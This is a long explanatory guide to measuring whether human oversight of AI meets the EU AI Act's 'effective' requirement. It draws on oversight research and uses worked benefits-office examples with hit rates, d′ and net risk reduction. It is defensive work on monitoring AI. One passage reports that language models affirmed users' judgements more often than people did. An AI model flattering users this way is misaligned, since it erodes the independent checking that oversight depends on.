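# How to Measure Whether Human Supervision of AI Is Effective, and How to Write the Measures into Technical Standards

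## What is human supervision of AI, and why does it need measuring?

Human supervision of AI is the job of monitoring an AI system and intervening to prevent harm. Laws and technical standards call it "human oversight". The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively", but no one has yet produced an agreed test of whether supervisors stop the errors they are assigned to stop.

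In a benefits office, an AI system might read each claim and recommend that the office pay it, refuse it or investigate it for fraud. A caseworker sees the recommendation beside the file and accepts or changes it. Public bodies in the UK already use AI to detect benefit fraud, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. If the caseworker accepts a wrong refusal, a family may lose its income. She can also introduce an error of her own by overturning a correct recommendation.

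Software marks the scans that it rates as suspicious, and a radiologist checks them and decides which patients to call back. He can correct a false alarm. But if he looks only at the marked scans, he cannot find a tumour in an unmarked one, however skilled and attentive he is.

Another example is a software developer who works with an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent writes code and asks for permission before it runs a command or deletes a file. The developer reviews each proposed action and clicks to approve or refuse it, perhaps a hundred times a day, and some of these actions cannot be undone.

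In all three cases a person reviews single outputs, and nothing happens until that person decides. Engineers call this "human in the loop". The developer could instead let the agent run, watch its activity on a screen and step in only when something looks wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this "human on the loop". A manager in the benefits office reads last quarter's decisions together and may find that refusals have doubled in one district, which no caseworker could see from a single file. The closest established term for her role is "human in command", which refers to people who decide how the AI functions at a high level, though reviewing patterns over time is only part of that job.

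A person can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so they need different tests. For single outputs, the test is whether each verdict was right. For a live system, speed also matters, because a correct decision to stop an agent does little good after the agent has deleted the files. For patterns over time, the test is often whether anyone noticed them.

### Why a person's presence proves little

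In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report of an inquiry it had opened in July 2025. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. It examined whether existing law protects people from harm by AI, such as workers whom a system flags for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and concluded that the law leaves serious gaps.

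The committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful human involvement, according to its own summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The distinction matters legally in the UK because data protection law attaches particular safeguards to automated decisions. If mere presence were enough, an organisation with a token reviewer could argue that a person had taken the decision and that the safeguards did not apply.

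According to Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee reasoned that a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach an objective view, one not simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, draws on engineering to add that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. He cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that such policies often assume abilities people do not reliably have and can give false reassurance about a flawed system. The UK government had two months to answer the committee. That deadline has passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

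A simple calculation shows why a human's presence is weak evidence of effective supervision. Suppose the AI in the benefits office gets 95 of every 100 recommendations right. A caseworker who approves all of them unread will reach the right result 95 times. Her colleague reads every file, catches three of the five errors and makes none of her own, so she approves 97 and is right 98 times. The two look almost identical in the office's records. They differ only in how they handle the five wrong recommendations, and nobody can identify those five without a reference truth, which is a correct answer established independently of both the AI and the caseworker.

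People who are trying to do the job properly can still approve output without reading it, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study from November 2026 in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked.

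This was a laboratory task on one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The fall in accuracy also combines two effects, since a physician whose AI stops working may follow its bad advice and also loses the good advice she had before. The share who noticed is more informative about supervision, because someone who has not noticed that a system is failing has no reason to stop it.

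### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act places most of its duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer, which Article 3 defines. The provider develops the AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the benefits example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. The caseworker works for the deployer and supervises a product that somebody else designed.

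The rules on supervision are in Article 14, again in the European Commission's text. Paragraph 1 sets a requirement of design. Providers must build a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, in such a way that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. Paragraph 2 gives the purpose. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system as intended and under misuse that one could reasonably foresee. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which makes the supervisor something like a last line of defence. (A later paragraph lists five abilities that the system must give to her.)

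A provider could satisfy the first of these two paragraphs with a clear screen and a stop button, even if most supervisors used them badly. The second concerns harm, and whether harm falls depends on how supervisors use those tools. The word "effectively" might connect the two requirements, but Article 3 of the Act, which defines 68 terms, defines neither "effective" nor "human oversight". It does define risk, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. One defensible reading, then, is that supervision is effective if it lowers the probability or the severity of harm, though the Act does not specify by how much.

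Providers still have some time to comply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems past the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. The same dates apply to Article 14, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* confirms. Annex III fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

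Software that helps decide who receives a benefit would normally come under essential services, so the earlier date applies to the caseworker's system. The radiologist's system would follow in 2028 if it counts as high-risk AI within a regulated product. Writing code is not an Annex III field, so many coding agents will fall outside Article 14, even though the people supervising them face the same problem.

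### How a standard turns a legal aim into something to check

EU product law usually states an aim and leaves the technical detail to a standard, which sets out a way to meet that aim. An assessor then checks whether the product meets the aim. A provider who wants to know what "effectively overseen" means for screen design would look in the standard.

The most important kind of standard here is the harmonised standard, a European standard that explains how to meet a legal requirement and that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes how these standards are made. The Commission first sends a request to the European standardisation bodies. For the AI Act, two of them, CEN and CENELEC, work through a joint committee called JTC 21, where experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the text. Commission officials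 attend the committee's meetings but do not draft. After the standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the law and decides whether to cite it. The request for the AI Act covers ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight, for which a draft is in progress.

Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, systems built to it gain a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that such a system meets the requirements the standard covers, and the burden is on them to prove otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider who does not use it gives up this advantage. Under Article 40, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

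The experts' choice of requirements therefore matters a great deal. If the eventual standard on oversight required only a training plan and a stop button, and the Commission accepted and cited it, a provider with both could claim the presumption. An authority that suspected the supervisors of missing most errors would then have to gather the proof itself.

The Act calls this checking conformity assessment and defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements. The provider often does it. In the European Commission's text of the Act before the Digital Omnibus, Article 43 had providers assess their own systems in every Annex III field except biometrics. For biometrics, a provider that had applied harmonised standards in full could assess itself or use a notified body, which is an officially recognised outside assessor. Other biometrics providers had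 to use a notified body. AI in regulated products went through the procedure that already applied to the product. The company that sells the benefits software would therefore assess its own product, and if the criterion were vague, it would have little reason to record a fail.

Precise criteria are hard to write for AI. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give stochastic behaviour and dependence on data as two of the reasons. Stochastic behaviour means that chance affects what the system does, so the same input can give different outputs. A tester who loads a steel cable until it snaps can expect the next cable from the batch to snap at about the same weight. AI systems are less consistent, and supervised AI systems are even less so, because a caseworker supervising one may perform differently late on a Friday afternoon than in a test on Tuesday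 morning.

### Measure, benchmark and standard

A measure is a number or a qualitative judgement that describes how a supervisor performs. One example is the hit rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the supervisor catches. The careful caseworker in the example above caught three of five errors, a hit rate of 60%. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because the errors may have been obvious, or she may have had an hour for each file while her colleagues had four minutes.

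A benchmark is a measure with a fixed test and a point of comparison. To build one around the hit rate, the benefits office could give every caseworker the same 200 files, with the same time limit and 20 planted errors hidden among them. A planted error is a wrong AI output that testers insert to see whether the supervisor catches it. The office could then compare each score with those of experienced staff, or with scores from before it redesigned the screen. AI researchers mostly use "benchmark" for tests of AI models, but a benchmark for supervisors tests a person working with a particular AI, screen and workload. If any of these changes, the score may change too.

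A standard is a document that sets out what an organisation should do or show. It can contain a benchmark and an acceptance criterion, which is a rule fixed before the test for deciding whether a result is a pass, such as finding 16 of the 20 planted errors. Many standards contain neither. In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard for the AI Act on how providers manage quality. Digital Policy Alert classes it as an organisational requirement in *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. A standard on oversight could likewise require procedures, training and records but no score. A benchmark can also be used without a standard, as a research tool or an in-house exercise, but a poor result then has no consequence under the Act's system of conformity assessment.

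## What would make a supervisor count as effective?

Anyone who wants to measure supervision must first decide what counts as effective. Researchers and lawmakers have given at least four answers. These are easiest to compare when applied to the same two people.

Suppose two caseworkers in the benefits office each review 100 of the software's recommendations in a month, and five in each set are wrong. Clara is trained on the software and has full authority to overturn it. She reads every file but catches none of the five errors. Daniel is untrained and does not read the files. He overturns every refusal of a northern claim because he used to work in the northern district and is fond of the people there. That month, a data fault makes the software wrongly refuse four northern claims in his set, and it refuses no others from the district. Daniel therefore catches four of the five errors and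 introduces none of his own.

Daniel nearly meets one of the definitions of an effective supervisor and Clara nearly meets another, though few people would call either of them effective.

### Less harm

The most direct way to judge a supervisor's effectiveness is by results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the AI system. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar, draws on psychology, computer science, philosophy and law, and fits the AI Act's definition of risk.

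On this test Clara is ineffective, because all 100 of her files would have ended the same way without her. Daniel looks very good for that month, because he spared four families a wrongful refusal. But likelihood depends on how his way of working would turn out over many months, and in most of them he would overturn correct refusals in the north and miss errors everywhere else. His four catches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a single data fault caused all four errors and he has in effect passed only one trial. An outcome test can show that a result like his was luck, but only if it includes enough errors with enough different causes.

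Gaube and colleagues describe three ways supervisors can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the benefits software cannot read a scanned payslip and passes the claim to Clara, she has to understand the case well enough to take it over, but she does not have to discover that something is wrong. In error detection, she has to notice that a recommendation is wrong, even though it may look just like the right ones. Whether she succeeds depends on how visible the error is, how able she is to spot it, and whether the available intervention works.

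The third way is synergy, in which the supervisor overrides enough wrong outputs and leaves enough right ones alone that the person and AI together do better than either would alone. A caseworker who caught three of the software's five errors but overturned six correct recommendations would have some skill at detecting errors, but the office would end up with eight mistakes instead of five.

The framework has five preconditions that help explain why Clara failed, which a harm score does not. Three of them concern monitoring. First, the relevant information must be available to her. If the payslip that shows a refusal was wrongful is in another database, being careful will not help her. Second, she must detect the information, which is harder when the screen shows it among thirty other fields. Third, she must interpret it correctly. She might take a recorded income of zero to mean unemployment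 when the real cause was a failed data transfer.

The other two preconditions concern intervention. One is the supervisor's capability, which includes authority, skill, willingness to act, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the job. The other is that a feasible intervention exists. A developer may have every permission needed to stop a coding agent and still have no good option, because stopping it halfway would leave a database in a worse state than letting it finish. Clara's authority is thus only one part of one precondition. Her training may help with several of them but guarantees none. (The framework comes with a template in which organisations can document such arrangements.)

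### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also start from the aim of reducing risk, but they define effectiveness by what the supervisor has rather than what she achieves. She is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They reason that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, she knows which action, she can carry it out, and she wants to.

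Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It is missing when a stop button does not work, or when nobody in the office acts on the overrides that caseworkers enter. The paper's term for such choices is "pseudo-options". A tester can find them by pressing the button, or by checking whether an override changed the payment.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision at hand, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would cause. If Clara cannot explain what happens to a claim after she overturns a refusal, she lacks some of this knowledge.

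A supervisor has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A supervisor who catches errors in the first hour of a shift but misses similar ones in the last may have lost self-control.

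Fitting intentions are the hardest to check. The paper's extreme case is a racist who supervises university admissions software and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. He could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs. A more ordinary case is a manager who must correct unfairness in hiring software while also inviting only the candidates who look best on paper. A tester could compare overrides across groups of applicants, or find out what the employer rewards. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

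The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a situation that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than those who had one. These self-reports are better evidence about the sense of responsibility than about who could have prevented the crash. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can help or hinder supervision. A duty to explain her decisions may make a supervisor more attentive, but having to file a report after every override may lead her to let a doubtful output pass.

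Daniel clearly does not meet this definition. He has the power to overturn refusals but does not know that they are wrong, and his motive is affection for a district. Clara has the power and, we assume, the right intentions, so she probably lacks knowledge or self-control. This finding is more useful than a score of zero out of five alone, because the office can act on it.

The word "sufficient" is the weak point, because Sterz and colleagues count a supervisor's knowledge as sufficient if it is enough for her to achieve her objectives. Finding out whether Clara knows enough therefore requires checking whether she catches errors, which is the outcome test again. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given job requires.

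### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. A tester can observe some of these directly, but others are partly or wholly states of mind.

| Point | Ability | What a tester can observe | What stays in the mind |
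|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Whether she notices anomalies that the tester introduces | Her understanding |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Almost nothing directly | Her awareness |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Her explanation of a particular output | The interpretation she uses when nobody asks |
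| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether the override works and changes the result | Whether she feels free to use it |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Whether the control works and the halt is safe | Very little |

Point (b) is particularly hard to test, because a supervisor could describe automation bias perfectly in an interview and give in to it an hour later. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it is to enforce this awareness requirement in law, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses it as an example of what traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. A tester could instead measure how often supervisors accept wrong outputs, but that would test behaviour, and point (b) requires only awareness.

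Sterz and colleagues compared the list with their own conditions. Points (d) and (e) correspond to causal power and self-control, and points (a) and (c) to epistemic access. Almost nothing in the list corresponds to fitting intentions. They also noticed that point (c) covers the system's output but no point mentions its input. A caseworker who does not know which income records the software used may be unable to recognise a wrongful refusal.

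This is the definition under which Clara comes close to counting as effective. Paragraph 4 concerns the product the provider delivers. If the screen shows what a caseworker needs and the override works, the provider may well have complied, even if Clara catches nothing. Daniel's lack of training is the deployer's responsibility, because Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

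The list thus describes an opportunity to supervise well, but paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Sterz and colleagues expect courts will have to decide what that word means. They warn that the list is too vague to settle this in particular cases, so a technical standard based on it might not survive legal scrutiny.

### Responding to the right reasons

Philosophers came to this problem by studying autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what it would take for people to remain in control of, and so morally responsible for, a weapon that selects its own targets. They proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and meant them to apply to other technology as well.

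Tracking requires the whole decision-making system, including its human operators and their screens, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and the facts on which they depend, so that the system would have behaved differently if those facts had been different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail. It checked for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

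Daniel resembles that classifier, because he would have overturned the four northern refusals even if they had been correct. Clara has the opposite fault, since she approves recommendations whether they are right or wrong. A supervisor who tracks the facts rejects wrong recommendations and accepts right ones, and would still do so if the errors appeared in another district next month. Nobody does this perfectly, so *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree.

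Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Nobody satisfies this condition if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits office would also fail it if the software company's engineers knew about the data fault but Clara, who did not, was the only person expected to answer for the refusals.

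A person can have control in this sense and still cause harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. The same might be true of a manager who deliberately sets the benefits software to refuse too many claims. Their account is therefore better suited to judging who is responsible than whether risk has fallen.

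A further problem, raised by Kozlovski (2025) in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, is that the relevant reasons may not favour a single action. Investigating a doubtful claim protects public money but may delay the payment a family needs for rent. Two careful caseworkers could decide differently without either being wrong, so a tester who scored them against a single reference answer would record their disagreement as an error.

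### If people cannot do the job

These definitions describe a good supervisor, but they don't show that an organisation can find one. Ben Green, whose review Crick cites, doubts that organisations usually can. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which he posted in 2021 and published in 2022, sorts the 41 policies into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

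He argued that the evidence supports none of the three approaches. In most of the studies he reviewed, people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong, and their overrides often made matters worse. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, which is a problem for any approach that relies on the awareness in point (b). There were exceptions, such as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, in the United States, who overrode many of their software's errors. His evidence predates 2022, so it cannot establish how people perform with current systems or better-designed support.

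Green's second objection is that such policies give false reassurance, which can lead an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if the tool isn't allowed to change any sentence, it can't improve one.

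Requiring human supervision can also shift blame onto people with little power. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

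Clara is in a similar position. When a family complains, the office can say that a trained reviewer with full authority signed the refusal. But by Sterz and colleagues' reasoning, she is morally responsible for the missed error only if she had the power, knowledge and self-control to catch it. If the screen hid the relevant payslip, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the screen or bought the software.

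Green would assume by default that human oversight does not work and put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all, show with evidence that the proposed supervision works, and then submit its case to public review.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar who co-wrote the framework by Gaube and colleagues, develops this institutional approach. He would keep the supervisors but design the institution on the assumption that they may fail, much as a democracy limits its officials because some will be incompetent or corrupt. He separates people who can change a decision before it takes effect, as Clara can, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors. Both groups may lack competence or have bad incentives, so both need checks. His remedies include written justifications, group decisions, rights of appeal and the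 rotation of auditors, who might otherwise go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again.

Laux acknowledges that these remedies have drawbacks. Rotation can remove an auditor just as she has learned how the system works, and groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. Article 14(5) requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but Laux considers a group of two too small to gain much from pooling judgements.

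His approach deals well with the part of Green's objection about human failure, because an office that expects Clara to miss errors will have somebody check her work. It does less for the part about legitimacy, because more layers of review do not answer Green's argument that even perfect supervision would not redeem a system with an unjust purpose and could make it harder to oppose.

### Supervision as a relationship

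Laux distributes supervision among several people, but one could still assess each of them separately. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use an AI system relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect. She draws on research suggesting that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing arises through interaction and is not simply something an individual possesses.

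On this view, Clara's failure may have begun before she opened a file. If the caseworkers used to discuss odd claims over lunch and now consult the software instead, they may not notice that four strange refusals came from the same district. A colleague in the north might have recognised the fault, and a developer could have traced it. Banks worries that AI will replace these conversations. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them.

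Her essay is theoretical, and researchers still have to test whether better working relations lead to fewer missed errors. But she identifies a risk in testing supervisors individually. A caseworker who would normally ask a colleague about a doubtful claim may score badly without that help, and the score would be weak evidence of how the office performs.

### What a tester would measure

The outcome definition requires comparing the harm that occurs with Clara in place to the harm that would occur without her, on the same files and against a reference truth. This comparison should come first under any definition, because an office could meet every other requirement and still employ a reviewer who catches nothing. Since harm includes severity, the tester would also have to weigh a family's lost income against an overpayment instead of just counting errors.

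The conditions of Sterz and colleagues require separate checks of the controls and of the supervisor's knowledge, attention over a whole shift, and motives. Averaging the four results would be misleading, because a supervisor who meets three conditions and entirely lacks the fourth is not three-quarters effective. For Article 14(4), the tester would examine the product and would need several suitably trained people to try it. If only one of them misses an error, the fault may be that person's, but if all of them miss it, the provider has probably designed a poor screen.

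An experiment with matched files can test tracking. The tester would present the same claim with a right recommendation and with a wrong one, either to comparable caseworkers or to one caseworker after enough time to forget the first version. The verdict on the recommendation should change. The tester would then change an irrelevant detail, such as the claimant's district, and the verdict should stay the same. Clara would fail the first comparison and Daniel the second. For tracing, the tester would look for a named person who can explain the software's limits and accepts responsibility for its effects.

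Laux's reply suggests measuring the institution too, for example by counting the months before anyone in the office discovers that Clara has caught nothing. To apply Banks's account, the tester would also need to know whom Clara asks when a claim looks odd and whether anyone at the software company responds.

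## Which numbers describe a supervisor's performance?

To measure what a supervisor adds, a tester has to count her responses to wrong recommendations separately from her responses to right ones. Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse claims, and 50 are wrong. Nadia, a caseworker, reviews all 1,000 and overrides 68. The tester then compares her decisions with a reference truth.

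| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia overrides | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Nadia accepts | 20 | 912 | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Nadia's hit rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Her false-override rate is 38 out of 950, or 4%. Her override rate is 68 out of 1,000, or 6.8%. She was right in 30 of those 68 overrides, or 44%.

These percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Nadia had a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of only 4%, yet she made more false overrides than catches, because the software is right much more often than it is wrong. Of her overrides, 44% were right, compared with the 5% expected if she had picked files at random. That share also depends on how often the software makes errors. If it made 10 errors in 1,000 files instead of 50, and Nadia's hit rate and false-override rate stayed the same,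 she would make 6 right overrides and about 40 wrong ones, and the share would fall to 13%.

### The override rate

An office can calculate the override rate from its own log of decisions, without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Because the rate is so easy to calculate, an office may be tempted to offer it as proof that reviewers are doing their job.

A colleague of Nadia's who overrode 68 files at random would have the same override rate as she does. On average, he would catch 3.4 of the 50 errors (6.8%) and reverse about 65 correct recommendations. The override rates that real workplaces report are ambiguous in the same way.

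Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out what an override rate implies when the AI's accuracy is also known. In this example, their formulas give a range of 18 to 118 final errors. The best possible reviewer with 68 overrides would correct all 50 of the AI's errors and overturn 18 correct recommendations, while the worst would correct no errors and overturn 68 correct recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues also proved that a reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones will not, on average, do better than an AI that is right more than half the time.

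Extreme override rates are more informative. A reviewer who never overrides a recommendation catches no errors. If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who overrides more than 100 must add more errors than she corrects, because at most 50 of her overrides can be right. Nadia's rate of 6.8% lies between these extremes and is compatible with excellent supervision or none at all.

### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to act

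One reviewer may have a higher hit rate than another because they are better at recognising errors or because they object more readily. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that every file gives Nadia some evidence that the recommendation is wrong, such as an odd income figure or a missing payslip. All 1,000 files then fall along a line from not at all suspicious to very suspicious. The wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than the right ones, but the two groups overlap. Nadia overrides every recommendation beyond a certain point on the line. Her results depend on how far apart the two groups are for her and on where she puts that point.

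Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups. The criterion, c, is the distance of her cut-off point from the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that must decide when to act, gives the usual formulas. In the terms used here, they are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-override rate)]

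The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Nadia's hit rate of 60% becomes 0.25 and her false-override rate of 4% becomes −1.75. Her d′ is therefore 0.25 + 1.75, or about 2.0, and her c is about 0.75.

The colleague who overrides at random has a d′ of zero. Nadia's d′ of 2.0 means she can distinguish right from wrong recommendations fairly well, and her positive c means she needs more evidence than a neutral reviewer before she overrides. A neutral reviewer with the same d′ would catch 84% of the errors and wrongly override 16% of the right recommendations. That reviewer would make 194 overrides in total, nearly three times as many as Nadia.

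The distinction helps to show what training has changed. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after training, while their criterion moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12. Most of the improvement therefore came from better discrimination, although the training could have taught analysts to answer "AI" more often, since it showed them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. The theory also suits tests of individual workers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model tasks in which a candidate has to check an AI's work. If a test counted only the errors caught, a candidate who rejected everything would get full marks.

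One weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the evidence for both groups follows bell curves of equal width. It also fails at perfect scores, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. A common remedy is to count 50 catches out of 50 as 49.5, but the result then depends partly on that convention, especially if the test contains few errors. A single d′ also combines performance on different kinds of error, so Nadia could have a d′ of 2.0 while catching every misread payslip and missing every error caused by a failed data transfer.

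### When the error is unfairness

An output can be accurate and still be unfair. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) count both inaccuracy and unfairness as errors that a supervisor should detect, and apply signal detection theory to each. They call the willingness to report an error "response bias", which does not mean prejudice here. They give examples of how the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity and response bias.

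They consider the theory straightforward to apply to inaccuracy. For unfairness, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one a tester cannot tell a hit from a false alarm. Suppose 20% of claims from the north and 10% from the south fail the legal conditions, and the software refuses exactly those claims. A reviewer who reports the software as unfair to the north scores a hit if fairness means equal refusal rates, but raises a false alarm if it means treating equally eligible people alike.

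Unfairness may also be visible only across many files, like the doubling of refusals that only the office manager could see. If the software wrongly refuses 2% of eligible claimants in the south and 6% in the north, a supervisor can see the difference only by comparing the two rates. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to supervisors who look at data from days or weeks.

To test such a supervisor, the office would have to use batches of decisions instead of files. It could show her a month's decisions at a time, with a disparity planted in some months, and record whether she reports it. A year of real work would then supply only twelve trials. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that can help by prompting users to check suspicious outputs. If she used it, the test would measure her and the monitor together.

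### From errors to harm

When the only options are to pay or refuse, each override reverses the result. Nadia corrects 30 errors and introduces 38. The office ends up with 58 errors, the 20 she missed plus the 38 she introduced, instead of the 50 it would have had without her.

Whether she has made things worse depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that all 50 of the software's errors are wrongful refusals, and that all 38 of Nadia's false overrides pay claims that the office should have refused. Suppose too that a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as an undue payment. Without Nadia the expected harm is 50 × 10, or 500 units. With her it is 20 × 10 + 38 × 1, or 238 units, a fall of 52%. That percentage is the net risk reduction:

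Net risk reduction = (harm without the supervisor − harm with the supervisor) ÷ harm without the supervisor

If every override reverses the result, the same quantity equals:

hit rate − false-override rate × (right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

For Nadia this is 0.60 − 0.04 × 19 × 0.1, which again gives 0.52.

Nadia's net risk reduction also depends on the software's error rate. If an update reduced the software's errors from 50 to 5 in 1,000, there would be 199 right recommendations for each wrong one. If she performed exactly as well as before, with the same hit rate and false-override rate, her net risk reduction would be about −0.20, meaning that she would increase expected harm by a fifth. A supervisor's test result therefore may no longer hold after the model changes, even if the new model is better.

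The cost ratio also determines how willing Nadia should be to object. The table below compares her with other reviewers on the same 1,000 files, with harm in the same units. In the last two rows, her d′ stays at 2.0 and only her criterion changes.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | False overrides | Errors at the end | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Overrides 68 at random | 3 | 65 | 111 | 531 |
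| Nadia (c = 0.75) | 30 | 38 | 58 | 238 |
| Same sensitivity, more cautious (c = 1.47) | 16 | 6 | 40 | 346 |
| Same sensitivity, quicker to object (c = 0.32) | 38 | 88 | 101 | 212 |

The reviewer who is cautious about objecting leaves the fewest errors, but the one who objects quickly leaves the least harm. An office that rewards its staff for accuracy would push them to object less readily, and more families would wrongly lose their income.

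Of all these measures, net risk reduction comes closest to the aim of Article 14. Its weakness is that it depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false override, which is a value judgement on which two honest assessors could differ. They can at least report the break-even point. Nadia makes 38 false overrides for every 30 catches, so she reduces harm if a missed error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false override. Averaging the harm can also hide a rare catastrophe. If some of Nadia's false overrides turned correct payments into refusals, they would harm families as much as the software's own errors do, and the tester would have to give them the same weight.

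### Relying on the AI at the right moments

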